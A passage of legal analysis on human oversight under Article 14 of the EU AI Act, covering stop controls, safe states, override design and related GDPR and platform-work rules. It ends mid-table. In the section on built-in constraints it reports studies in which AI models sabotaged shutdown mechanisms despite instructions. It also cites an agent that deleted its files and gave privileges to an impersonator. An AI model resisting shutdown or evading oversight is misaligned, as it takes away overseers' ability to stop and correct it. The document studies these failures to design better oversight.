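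Nannini and colleagues would use the findings of the provider's risk management process to decide what is proportionate. This gives the phrase a testable meaning, but the provider carries out the assessment, so a provider that underestimates its risks also reduces its duties until an authority or assessment body challenges it.

### Constraints the system cannot override

*Recital 73* calls for oversight measures that guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. Article 14 does not expressly require such constraints. The recital also calls for mechanisms to help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene".

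The Court of Justice of the European Communities held in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) that a law's preamble, including its recitals, has no binding force and can't justify departing from the law's provisions or interpreting them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. German customs had reclaimed an export refund on cheese because the cheese was intended for processing. One recital stated that the refund rates were for cheese intended for direct consumption, but since the recital wasn't binding, the cheese could still qualify.

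Recital 73 does not contradict Article 14, so a court may use the recital to interpret "effectively overseen". If an agent can switch off its own stop control, its provider will struggle to explain how anyone oversees the agent effectively.

A written instruction to the underlying AI model is not such a constraint. Nannini and colleagues point out that a model may learn to evade oversight from its training data, or because training rewarded evasion, and may then do so despite clear instructions. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials that Schlatter and colleagues ran on thirteen models. To finish a task, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, made most models more likely to resist shutdown.

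These artificial tests show that resistance is possible, not that it is common. In another benchmark Perez cites, based on realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate for resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the motives for misbehaviour it measured. Even so, a provider can't assume that a system will always obey an instruction.

The practical solution is to enforce the constraint in ordinary software outside the model. A model can't send an email by itself. It produces a request, and a conventional program with access to the account sends the message. The vendor could therefore have the mail server refuse any rejection letter that lacks the officer's release code. If the agents can't access the server's settings, the constraint will hold whatever the model produces.

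### Approval of every action

One disputed reading of Article 14 would require a person to approve everything a high-risk system does. The best argument for this reading is based on the phrase "in any particular situation". An officer who learns of a rejection only after the letter has gone out can't disregard it, and it may be too late to reverse it if the candidate has already accepted another job.

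The wording as a whole supports a less demanding rule. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) states that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, but does not require a person to be present. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match by certain biometric identification systems before the deployer acts on it. This express rule suggests that Article 14(4) does not already require prior confirmation in every case.

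Requiring the officer to approve every ranking could also weaken oversight. At thirty seconds each, 6,000 rankings would take fifty hours, and the officer would probably stop reading long before the end. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgment is part of the process but is not overseeing it. On the paper's account, effective oversight means being prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene. Oversight of this kind may protect people better than a rule requiring a human step in every decision.

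Checking only overall results would not be enough, however. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides pay rises, where the overseer checks only that overall results stay within a set level of parity between groups. This could reveal a biased pattern, but it would not let anyone correct a mistaken result for one employee, and Article 14(4) appears to require that ability. At the other extreme, *Judges-in-the-loop* considers judges who review each output of a decision support system and choose whether to follow it. A court may organise oversight this way, but the Act does not require every deployer to do so.

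Nannini and colleagues offer a workable middle position, in which the provider must arrange for an action to be approved in advance only where its irreversibility or its effect on fundamental rights would otherwise leave an unacceptable risk. They suggest holding back that action and any that depend on it while the rest of the work continues. The recruiting system could hold rejections based on failed register searches while it keeps inviting other candidates to interview.

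In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose moving much of the human work to before the agent starts. A person sets rules and limits, and decides when the agent must refer a matter back, then inspects the results and revises the rules. They consider this arguably in line with Article 14. The main objection is that rules written in advance can miss a situation nobody foresaw, which is when people most need a stop control. Baum and colleagues accept that overseers must still be able to intervene while the agent runs.

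Approving actions one at a time would still miss some failures. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine in 2025. The agent lost money over a month by granting discounts and selling metal cubes below cost. A supervisor might have approved each discount and noticed the problem only in the accounts. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight suits such systems poorly. Article 14(4) does require monitoring for unexpected performance, so the provider of a high-risk agent should show overseers running totals as well as individual decisions.

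### Selling a system that cannot stop safely

A provider might argue that it may sell a high-risk system with no safe way to stop it. Built-in measures are required only "when technically feasible", the ability to stop the system is required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14(4) refers to intervening in the system's operation *or* interrupting it. If an abrupt halt would be dangerous, handing over to manual control might be the better safeguard.

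That argument holds where stopping the system would add little or another intervention controls the risk, but not where people need a stop to prevent serious harm and nobody can provide one. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight, with no exception for technical difficulty, and Article 14(3) requires the provider to ensure it through one kind of measure or the other. If neither will work, the better reading is that the provider may not sell the system for that use, though it could still redesign the system or restrict its purpose.

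Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that a high-risk agent cannot comply with several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Such an agent might find new ways to combine its tools, or build up memories that gradually change how it works. If the provider can't detect these changes, it can't show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed. In their April 2026 paper, they call the requirements "already binding". After the postponement, the requirements do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

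The best reply is that an overseer can stop an agent without knowing why it changed, as when a recruiter sees interview invitations going to the wrong people. This reply works only for drift with visible symptoms. Article 14(4) also requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, and they may not notice a ranking that gradually places older candidates lower while each individual result looks plausible. The conclusion is therefore sound for drift that nobody can detect, but it does not amount to a ban on agents that adapt. Nannini and colleagues themselves recommend saving regular versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. A provider that can do this reliably has made the drift traceable.

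### Who may stop, on what evidence and with what consequence

Perez argues that the Act requires a stop control but lacks adequate rules for using it. The Act does not specify who may order a halt, what evidence justifies one, or what happens if the halt fails, comes too late or is a mistake.

He had two language models independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, mostly nobody had clear authority to act in incidents of economic or informational harm, while the technical means were mostly missing in incidents involving physical harm or agents. The 80% figure is probably too high, since harms that someone stops early are less likely to enter an incident database. The finding about authority matters more here, because it suggests that a stop button alone would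 not have prevented many harms of the kind a recruiting system can cause.

A defender of the Act would reply that it does identify who may stop the system, because the people to whom the deployer assigns oversight must have the necessary authority. The same law covers surgical robots and CV-sorting software, and no single threshold for the evidence needed to stop a system would suit both. The vendor's instructions and the employer's procedures can set a threshold for each use. For example, they could let the officer halt all rejections after finding three wrongly failed register searches in a day.

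This answers much of the objection about evidence but less of the one about consequences. If the officer stops recruitment for two days over what turns out to be a false alarm, Article 14 does not prevent the employer from disciplining the officer. An officer who expects to be disciplined will hesitate to use even a well-designed stop control.

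## Making outputs possible to disregard, override or reverse

The four powers in Article 14(4)(d) apply at different moments, so the provider has to design for each separately. An overseer can decline to use the system before it handles a case, disregard or override an output before it takes effect, or reverse the output afterwards.

### Designing for each power

The human resources officer must be able to decline to use the recruiting system for a candidate by removing the application before the ranking sub-agent scores it. The officer might do this for someone who spent ten years running a family business, if the vendor warns in its instructions that the ranking handles such careers badly. The officer needs to see incoming applications alongside the system's known limitations. The officer has this power in name only if the employer's software accepts only scored candidates, or if the officer's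 daily target makes no allowance for applications read by hand.

An officer can easily disregard an output, such as a score on a screen, if nothing happens until the officer acts, but this is harder when the output automatically triggers the next step. If a low rank triggers a rejection letter, the letter goes out even if the officer ignores the rank, so the officer needs to see which steps will follow and be able to block them. A hiring manager who finds a stored score a year later may also rely on it without knowing that the officer rejected it, so the system should hide the score or mark it as disregarded.

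After an override, the rest of the system must treat the officer's decision as final. For example, if the officer moves the lawyer whose register search failed from 4,100th place to the shortlist, the ranking sub-agent must not reverse that when it runs again overnight. The officer also needs the evidence behind the rank, in this case the CV and the failed search, to make a better decision than the system did.

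Some employers may want a manager to approve each override, for example to stop an officer from promoting a friend. This does little harm if the system holds the rejection until the manager answers. But if the manager takes three days and the rejection letter goes out after one, the officer can only make suggestions. An employer that wants the manager to decide should make the manager the overseer, since Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary authority. Extra paperwork can also weaken the power to override. An officer who can accept a ranking with one click but must write a paragraph to change it has a reason to leave doubtful rankings alone.

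To reverse an output, the officer needs a list of everything it caused, such as the rejection letter, the cancelled interview slot and any message to another firm. Changing "rejected" to "active" in a database reverses very little if nobody tells the candidate. The control must stay available for as long as someone can still undo the effects, so the system must keep a record of the state before the output. Some effects are permanent, such as another candidate having already taken the job. The officer can still reopen the file, but Article 14 does not require the employer to offer compensation.

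Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that the system record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. With such a log, the employer could discover that an overnight run had undone an override and see how often officers change the system's outputs.

### Approval, delay and later review

A person can make the decision before the system acts, during a delay in which the action can still be cancelled, or after the system has acted.

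| | Approval before action | Delay with a chance to cancel | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody does anything | The action does not happen | The action happens when the delay ends | The action has already happened |
| Reversibility | Best for effects that are hard to undo | Works for such effects if errors come to light in time | Safe only for effects that are easy to undo |
| Speed | As slow as the reviewers | A fixed wait | Immediate |
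| Volume | Limited by reviewers' time | High, if something alerts reviewers to the doubtful cases | High, usually with samples |
| Typical failure | Reviewers approve without reading | Nobody looks before the delay ends | The harm is done before anyone looks |

AESIA generally recommends human approval before a high-risk system's outputs take effect, even when there are many to approve. It is wary of later review because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse. In one of its examples, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose an insulin system proposes. In another, an official checks the amount of public aid a system proposes for each family.

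Both examples suit prior approval because the decision can wait for a person. If a pump adjusted the dose every few minutes, waiting for a doctor could harm the patient, so its provider would have to rely on fixed dose limits and alarms. The guide also accepts that people often cannot intervene in every action because there are too many. Its recommendation therefore makes more sense as a starting point, which a provider could relax for actions that are easy to undo, such as booking an interview.

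AESIA lets the deployer choose between prior approval and later review, and expects the provider to build the mechanisms for both. The provider still has some responsibility for that choice, because Article 14(3) requires it to identify the deployer's oversight measures before the sale. A vendor should not offer employers a setting that sends rejections without review unless it has assessed the risks.

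### Two people for a biometric match

The Act itself requires approval before action for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), as given in the European Commission's current text, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as a phone recognising its owner.

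Suppose a casino's cameras match a visitor to someone on its list of excluded gamblers, and two employees must check the match before a guard turns the visitor away. If each employee would miss one false match in ten, and they judge independently, together they will miss one in a hundred. If the second employee sees the first one's answer and follows it, they will still miss one in ten. The provider should therefore hide the first answer until the second employee has decided. Even then, they would probably miss more than one in a hundred, because a blurred image can mislead them both.

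The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception depends on a law, so a police force can't make that judgment for itself. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so an officer must still be able to disregard a match. A second check could cause long delays at a busy border, but the exception covers some of the settings where a false match can do the most damage, for example by leading to an arrest.

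### Reviewing 6,000 applications

The two-person rule does not cover recruitment, so the vendor and the employer have to decide how much to review. Reviewing 6,000 rankings at three minutes each would take one officer 300 hours, or about eight weeks.

Selective review would take much less time. Suppose 600 rankings have a warning sign, such as a failed register search or a score just below the cut-off. If the officer reads all of these and a random 200 of the other 5,400, the 800 files would take 40 hours.

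This review would include the lawyer with the failed register search. It would probably miss a nurse ranked near the bottom because the system misread her career break. Her result has no warning sign, so she has only about a 4% chance of being reviewed, through the random sample. If 1% of the 5,400 unflagged rankings are wrong, 54 candidates are affected. The sample would include two of them on average, and there is about a 13% chance that it would include none. A sample of this size can reveal a common fault, but it leaves most individual errors in place, even if the officer recognises every error in the files they review.

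A 24-hour hold on rejection messages gives the officer more time to review the files but does not ensure that anyone does. One officer can read 160 files in an eight-hour day, so if thousands of rejections enter the queue together, most will go out before the officer has read the files. A hold that starts on Friday evening will end before anyone returns to work, unless the vendor counts only working days.

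The hold is most useful against faults that affect many candidates at once. If the officer learns in the morning that a professional register was offline overnight, they could cancel every rejection that relied on it with a single command. Without the hold, the employer would have to write to all those candidates to withdraw letters they had already read.

The two measures work better together. The system could hold rejections that show a warning sign until the officer approves them, and release the others after 24 hours. This would still miss errors that only the candidate could recognise, such as a register entry that belongs to someone with the same name. The employer could catch some of these by sending candidates the provisional result and the main facts behind it, and inviting corrections before any rejection becomes final.

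Even with both measures, 5,200 rankings would take effect without anyone reading them. Article 14 probably allows this if the officer can intervene in any of those cases, but data protection law may not.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

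The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to share the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

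The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would lose protection whenever two firms split the work. The agency could say it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

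Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If an employer's officers almost always follow the ranking, a court might similarly treat the ranking as the decision, even though an officer approves each result. The employer could reply that its officers agree with the ranking because it is accurate. The judgment does not set a maximum rate of agreement, so the employer's best evidence would be records showing that officers read the applications and sometimes reached a different result.

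An override that nobody uses could therefore satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act and still leave the employer in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. Nannini and colleagues list agents that rank candidates and draft rejection emails as subject to both laws. The 5,200 unread rankings are the clearest problem, because a recital of the GDPR gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers. Holding a rejection for 24 hours does not make it a human decision if nobody considers it.

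The employer would need one of the exceptions for those candidates. Consent is a weak basis if candidates must agree in order to be considered at all. The employer might instead argue that the number of applications makes automated rejection necessary for entering into a contract. That argument is harder to sustain when five officers could read all 6,000 files in about eight working days.

Even if the employer can rely on consent or contractual necessity, Article 22 gives candidates the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This is its main addition for individuals, because Article 14 gives the power to override to the employer's officer, not to the candidate. The employer will often need the system's reversal controls to honour these rights, because most candidates will complain only after they are rejected.

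The exception for contracts may become wider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could make it instead. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed Article 14. If the proposal becomes law, the employer's argument would not fail merely because five officers were available.

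Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that firms could justify automation simply by having built their business model around it. That risk is real, but the employer would still have to show that the decision was necessary and offer human intervention on request.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights group where Domínguez de Olazábal works, reported that an early Council compromise draft had dropped the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the existing wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but also appears to keep the Commission's wider view of necessity. It adds that a firm choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. That condition would not help a candidate who wants a person to decide, because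 it compares automated methods only with each other.

The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. The current Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions adopt a final text.

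### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) has stricter rules for digital labour platforms, such as food delivery apps. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision. The article has no exception for urgent cases. If a delivery app's AI agent detects possible fraud by a courier at midnight, it can alert staff but can't suspend the account and leave the review until morning.

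The rule could also affect less obvious decisions. A recital defines restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. An agent that gradually stopped offering jobs to a courier with poor ratings might therefore be taking a decision that the directive reserves for a person. The platform could argue that it was only allocating work, which the directive allows automated systems to do, but that argument would weaken as the number of jobs approached zero.

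Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system takes or supports. For the most serious decisions, such as suspensions and refusals to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may include changing the system or ceasing to use it. Article 14 imposes no equivalent duties, even though reversing a decision often comes too late to restore what a person has lost.

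The platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but read literally, the directive requires it to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of adopting it, so the correction can be due before the reply. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March, but the suspension, if unlawful, must be corrected by 15 March. A careful platform would therefore review suspensions without waiting for a complaint.

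Member states had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2831*, 2024). A directive does not normally impose duties on private firms by itself, so workers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for national legislation.

Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee these systems and to give them the authority to override automated decisions. It bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising these people for exercising their functions, which Article 14 does not. Under Article 10, a supervisor at a delivery app who reinstates fifty couriers after a doubtful fraud alert has legal protection if the alert turns out to be correct.

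## Building a stop that leaves the system in a safe state

Overriding results one at a time works only if people can keep up with the system. When a fault affects every case, the overseer has to act on the system itself. Article 14(4)(e), in the European Commission's current text, provides for either intervening in the system or interrupting it.

Intervening means changing what a system does while it keeps running, whereas interrupting means stopping it. A human resources officer might intervene by blocking all rejection letters but letting the ranking continue. Grammatically, the safe-state requirement applies only to interruption, but an intervention that created a new danger would hardly be effective oversight under Article 14(1).

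The article allows a stop button or "a similar procedure", so the control could be a typed command, a key switch or a setting that diverts work to staff. It should still work much like a button, so an email that the vendor's help desk answers the next morning would not be enough for a system that acts every minute. AESIA reads the provision as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. It recommends immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supported. Those measures do not guarantee a safe state, because the process has no support until the plan takes effect, which could take an hour.

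### Defining a safe state

Because the Act does not define "safe state", the provider has to work out what it means for each system. A sensible aim is a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm and the halt itself causes none. Five questions help to find it:

- Which people, processes and other software depend on the system?
- What happens to them if it ceases at once?
- What takes over, and how soon?
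- What must survive the halt, such as unfinished cases, records and protective functions?
- Who may restart the system, and on what evidence?

Candidates and the employer depend on recruiting software, but pausing it for a day rarely hurts anyone, and officers can read urgent applications by hand. The system must preserve the applications, the officers' overrides and the list of letters waiting to go out. Its safe state is therefore close to "off", with all pending letters on hold.

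A system that answers emergency calls is harder to stop safely because people keep calling after it stops. Which state is safe also depends on the time of day, since a control room with twenty staff at noon may have five at night. Sometimes every available state does some harm, and the provider has to find the one that does the least.

### Stop categories and emergency stops

Machine builders have dealt with this problem for decades. IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, summarises them, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes the matching American categories. The software equivalents in the table are analogies and do not come from the standard.

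| Category | In a machine | Nearest equivalent in software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | End the program and cut its access at once |
| 1 | Power stays on to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then goes off | Finish or hand over current work, then shut down |
| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop and the power stays on | Pause, ready to resume |

The builder chooses a stop category based on the risks and the machine's function. A heavy flywheel may spin for minutes after the power goes off, so a powered brake can make it safe sooner. Emergency stops use category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves the machine energised.

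How a machine stops can matter even when the machine is simple. Perez describes escalators that come to rest gently within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) in an ordinary stop. An emergency stop is immediate and can injure riders.

Cutting the power stops a motor from driving anything, but ending a program does not withdraw what it has already sent. If someone shuts down the recruiting system's messaging sub-agent, 300 rejection letters may still be waiting on the mail server. A category 0 stop in software can therefore be both abrupt and incomplete. In a category 2 pause, the system keeps its permissions, which is convenient after a false alarm but dangerous if an intruder has taken control.

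ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), also known as ISO 13850, requires that a single human action start an emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, but it must not create additional hazards or impair protective functions, such as releasing trapped people.

The most useful principle for AI is that the designer must consider the effects of a stop in advance, so that the person deciding whether to press the button does not have to. If stopping a call-handling system could leave callers without help, the provider should build the handover to staff into the stop control. A warning to reconsider would leave the problem to the overseer, who has the least time to solve it.

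ISO also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. It exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. This exemption lends some support to the looser reading of "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4), which lets a provider leave out a stop that would add nothing. It does not support leaving one out merely because the system is difficult to stop.

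### Machines that contain AI

The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The main law on AI in machines will therefore be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which has its own requirements on starting and stopping. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

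The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the final text of the amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026). Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to conform to the machinery requirements on high-risk AI.

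Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules in the meantime. Its example is a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. The gap is smaller than the article suggests, because the AI Act's rules for other Annex I products also start on 2 August 2028. The gap would become serious if the Commission missed its deadline or wrote weaker requirements.

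The forklift also shows why stopping only the AI component can be unsafe. If the driver switches off a faulty collision detector and the truck keeps its normal speed, the truck may be more dangerous than before. A safer design would stop the truck or limit it to walking pace, and tell the driver that the detector is off. The new requirements will need to cover the machine and its AI together.

### Cancelling orders in financial markets

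The machine standards give little guidance on actions in progress, meaning instructions issued but not completed when a stop is ordered. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading address them directly. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, reproduced in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. Halting only the algorithm would leave those orders on the market, where other traders could still accept them.

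A firm asked whether the duty to have kill functionality required a single button that cancels everything. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's financial markets regulator, describes the duty as being able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately in an emergency. "Similar procedure" in the AI Act could sensibly be read the same way, in terms of the result the procedure must achieve.

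Article 12 also requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The firm can then stop one faulty algorithm and leave the rest running. Without such records, a stop may have to affect much more than the faulty part. In June 2026 a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

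A provider of recruiting software could copy both features by keeping a list of every outstanding message and booking, labeling each with the sub-agent and software version that produced it, and letting the officer cancel them by group.

However, cancelling orders does not always leave a firm safe. Suppose an algorithm has bought €10 million of shares and placed an order to sell futures of the same value, to protect the firm if prices fall. If the firm cancels that order and prices fall by 3%, it loses €300,000. The stop worked as the law requires, but it left the firm unprotected, and someone still has to decide what to do with the shares.

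Trading exchanges also accept standard messages that cancel an order, but most AI systems have no equivalent. No message can undo an email that a candidate has read or an ambulance's trip to the wrong street. The provider has to build in a delay before such actions take effect or plan how to repair the harm.

The trading venue also provides a backup outside the firm. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if the member is technically unable to do so. Similarly, a mail server that can hold an agent's letters lets the overseer act when the agent's own controls have failed.

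### Shutting down in sequence

A refinery or chemical reactor holds material under heat and pressure, so an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or toxic release it was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Perez describes an automatic layer, the safety instrumented system, whose sensors and valves bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also brings the plant to that state.

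Software can use the same default. A telephone switch could send calls to staff whenever an AI system fails to report for five seconds. This would protect callers even if nobody had noticed the fault. The switch needs its own access controls, because an attacker who can reach the main system may try to disable the switch too. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

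The sensors are harder to copy, because a plant has known pressure limits but no gauge shows that a ranking is unfair or that a call has the wrong priority. Even good measurements do not help if people misread them. In a 2014 chemical release that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, operators received several alarms but attributed them to a familiar problem with condensate.

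A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Too few hand brakes were set to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When a fire broke out, firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

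An AI system could fail in a similar way. Staff who take over from it might rely on a transcription service that runs on the same server, and they would lose that service if the vendor later switched off the server to investigate the fault. The provider should therefore check what the fallback depends on and tell everyone who might switch any of it off.

### Stopping a system that answers emergency calls

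Annex III covers AI systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending help. Suppose one such system answers every call to a regional control room, takes the address, asks about symptoms and sets a priority. Two calls arrive each minute and each lasts four minutes, so eight are in progress at any time. Four call-takers are free to step in immediately, and six more can join after ten minutes.

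After an update, the system begins to misclassify the slurred speech of stroke patients as drunkenness and to give these patients a low priority. This affects one call in 50, or more than two an hour. The overseer notices and decides to act.

In an immediate halt, the eight callers lose their connection and ring again. In a controlled halt, the system finishes those eight calls while staff take all new ones. In a reduced mode, the system keeps answering and recording addresses and symptoms, but a person sets every priority, so staff spend two minutes on each call instead of four.

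| | Immediate halt | Controlled halt with handover | Reduced mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most callers waiting for a person at once | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Longest wait | 7.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Time until the queue clears | 30 minutes | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Remaining exposure to the fault | None | Eight calls, unless staff check them | None, if staff set priorities properly |

These figures hold if calls arrive evenly and staff answer them in order. Real calls come in bursts, so the waits would be longer, especially in the reduced mode, where the first four call-takers have no time to spare.

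The immediate halt removes the fault fastest but probably does the most harm. It makes some callers wait more than seven minutes, which could be fatal for someone whose heart has stopped. The fault has only about a 15% chance of affecting any of the eight unfinished calls, and staff could check those calls' priorities before sending help.

Reduced mode works best for this fault, but it is an intervention rather than a stop, because the system keeps running. The control room still needs a way to halt the system completely. A good stop control would combine the two. One press would immediately hand all priorities to staff and summon the six reserves, and the system would shut down once the reserves were at their desks. On the same assumptions, at most four callers would be waiting for a person at any time.

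The right way to stop the system depends on the fault. If the system is recording wrong addresses or telling callers to do something dangerous, leaving it on calls is worse than making callers wait in a queue. The provider should therefore add a separate control that cuts the system off entirely, and that triggers automatically if the gradual stop does not begin within a few seconds.

A system that stops gradually also has to show the overseer that the stop is working. On modern trains, a passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, because passengers can leave more safely at a platform. Perez describes how smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013. Passengers pulled the alarm, and when they saw little or no response, about thirteen climbed out onto the track. An overseer who presses a stop button and sees the system still taking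 calls may also do something rash, such as pulling out a cable. The screen should immediately confirm the order to stop and show which calls remain.

A mistaken stop would cause the same queues without removing any fault. The risk is greater if anyone can trigger one. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The system therefore needs to verify who is ordering a stop, but a slow login would defeat the purpose of an emergency control. A physical button inside a locked control room avoids both problems, as long as the system also has a secure remote control for when nobody can reach the room.

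### Restarting

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop remains in effect until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must only permit a restart, not start the machine. Many servers, however, automatically relaunch any program that ends unexpectedly. This could restart the call-handling system seconds after the overseer stopped it, so the stop control has to disable automatic relaunching as well. The system also must not resume old tasks without review. A recruiting system that restarts after a week could send letters that the officer meant to cancel.

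Article 14 does not specify who may restart a system or when, and Perez finds that AI laws generally neglect the question. Aviation has a better-developed practice. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that each aircraft needed before it could fly again. When they grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery fires, they required airlines to modify the battery system before returning the aircraft to service. Both orders made the return to service depend on evidence that the danger was gone, rather than on a set date or the end of the accident investigation.

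The control room could apply the same test. The provider would replay recorded calls to reproduce the fault, correct it and show that the new version recognises strokes without making other errors. The system could then return in reduced mode, in which staff would set priorities and compare them with its suggestions. Only later would it set priorities itself. Anthropic also brought back its two withdrawn models in stages, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing their safeguards that had prompted the US directive.

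This much proof would be excessive after a false alarm. Keeping ten people on the telephones for several days would exhaust them and take the six reserves away from their other work. Instead, the overseer could restart the system once a second person has checked the evidence and confirmed that there was no fault. In either case, the deployer should decide whether to restart. The provider knows most about the repair, but it has a commercial interest in getting its product running again.

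## Choosing and preparing the people who hold the controls

Providers build the controls that Article 14 requires, but they depend on deployers to find people able to use them. The official text of Article 26(2), given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

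The Act does not define these terms or specify how much of each is "necessary". Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so an employer may appoint one full-time officer or ten part-time ones, provided that each is capable of the job.

A weaker duty covers everyone who operates AI on a firm's behalf. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that these people had sufficient AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that firms now only have to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A recital to the European Union's amending regulation explains that the stricter duty burdened smaller firms in particular. The amendments left Article 26(2) alone, so an employer can't use the softer Article 4 to justify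 appointing an overseer who doesn't understand the ranking.

Firms often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the human resources officer could recognise a failed register search or has time to look for one.

### Four requirements a deployer can check

More useful evidence would test each of the four requirements separately.

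| Requirement | Possible check | In the recruiting example |
|---|---|---|
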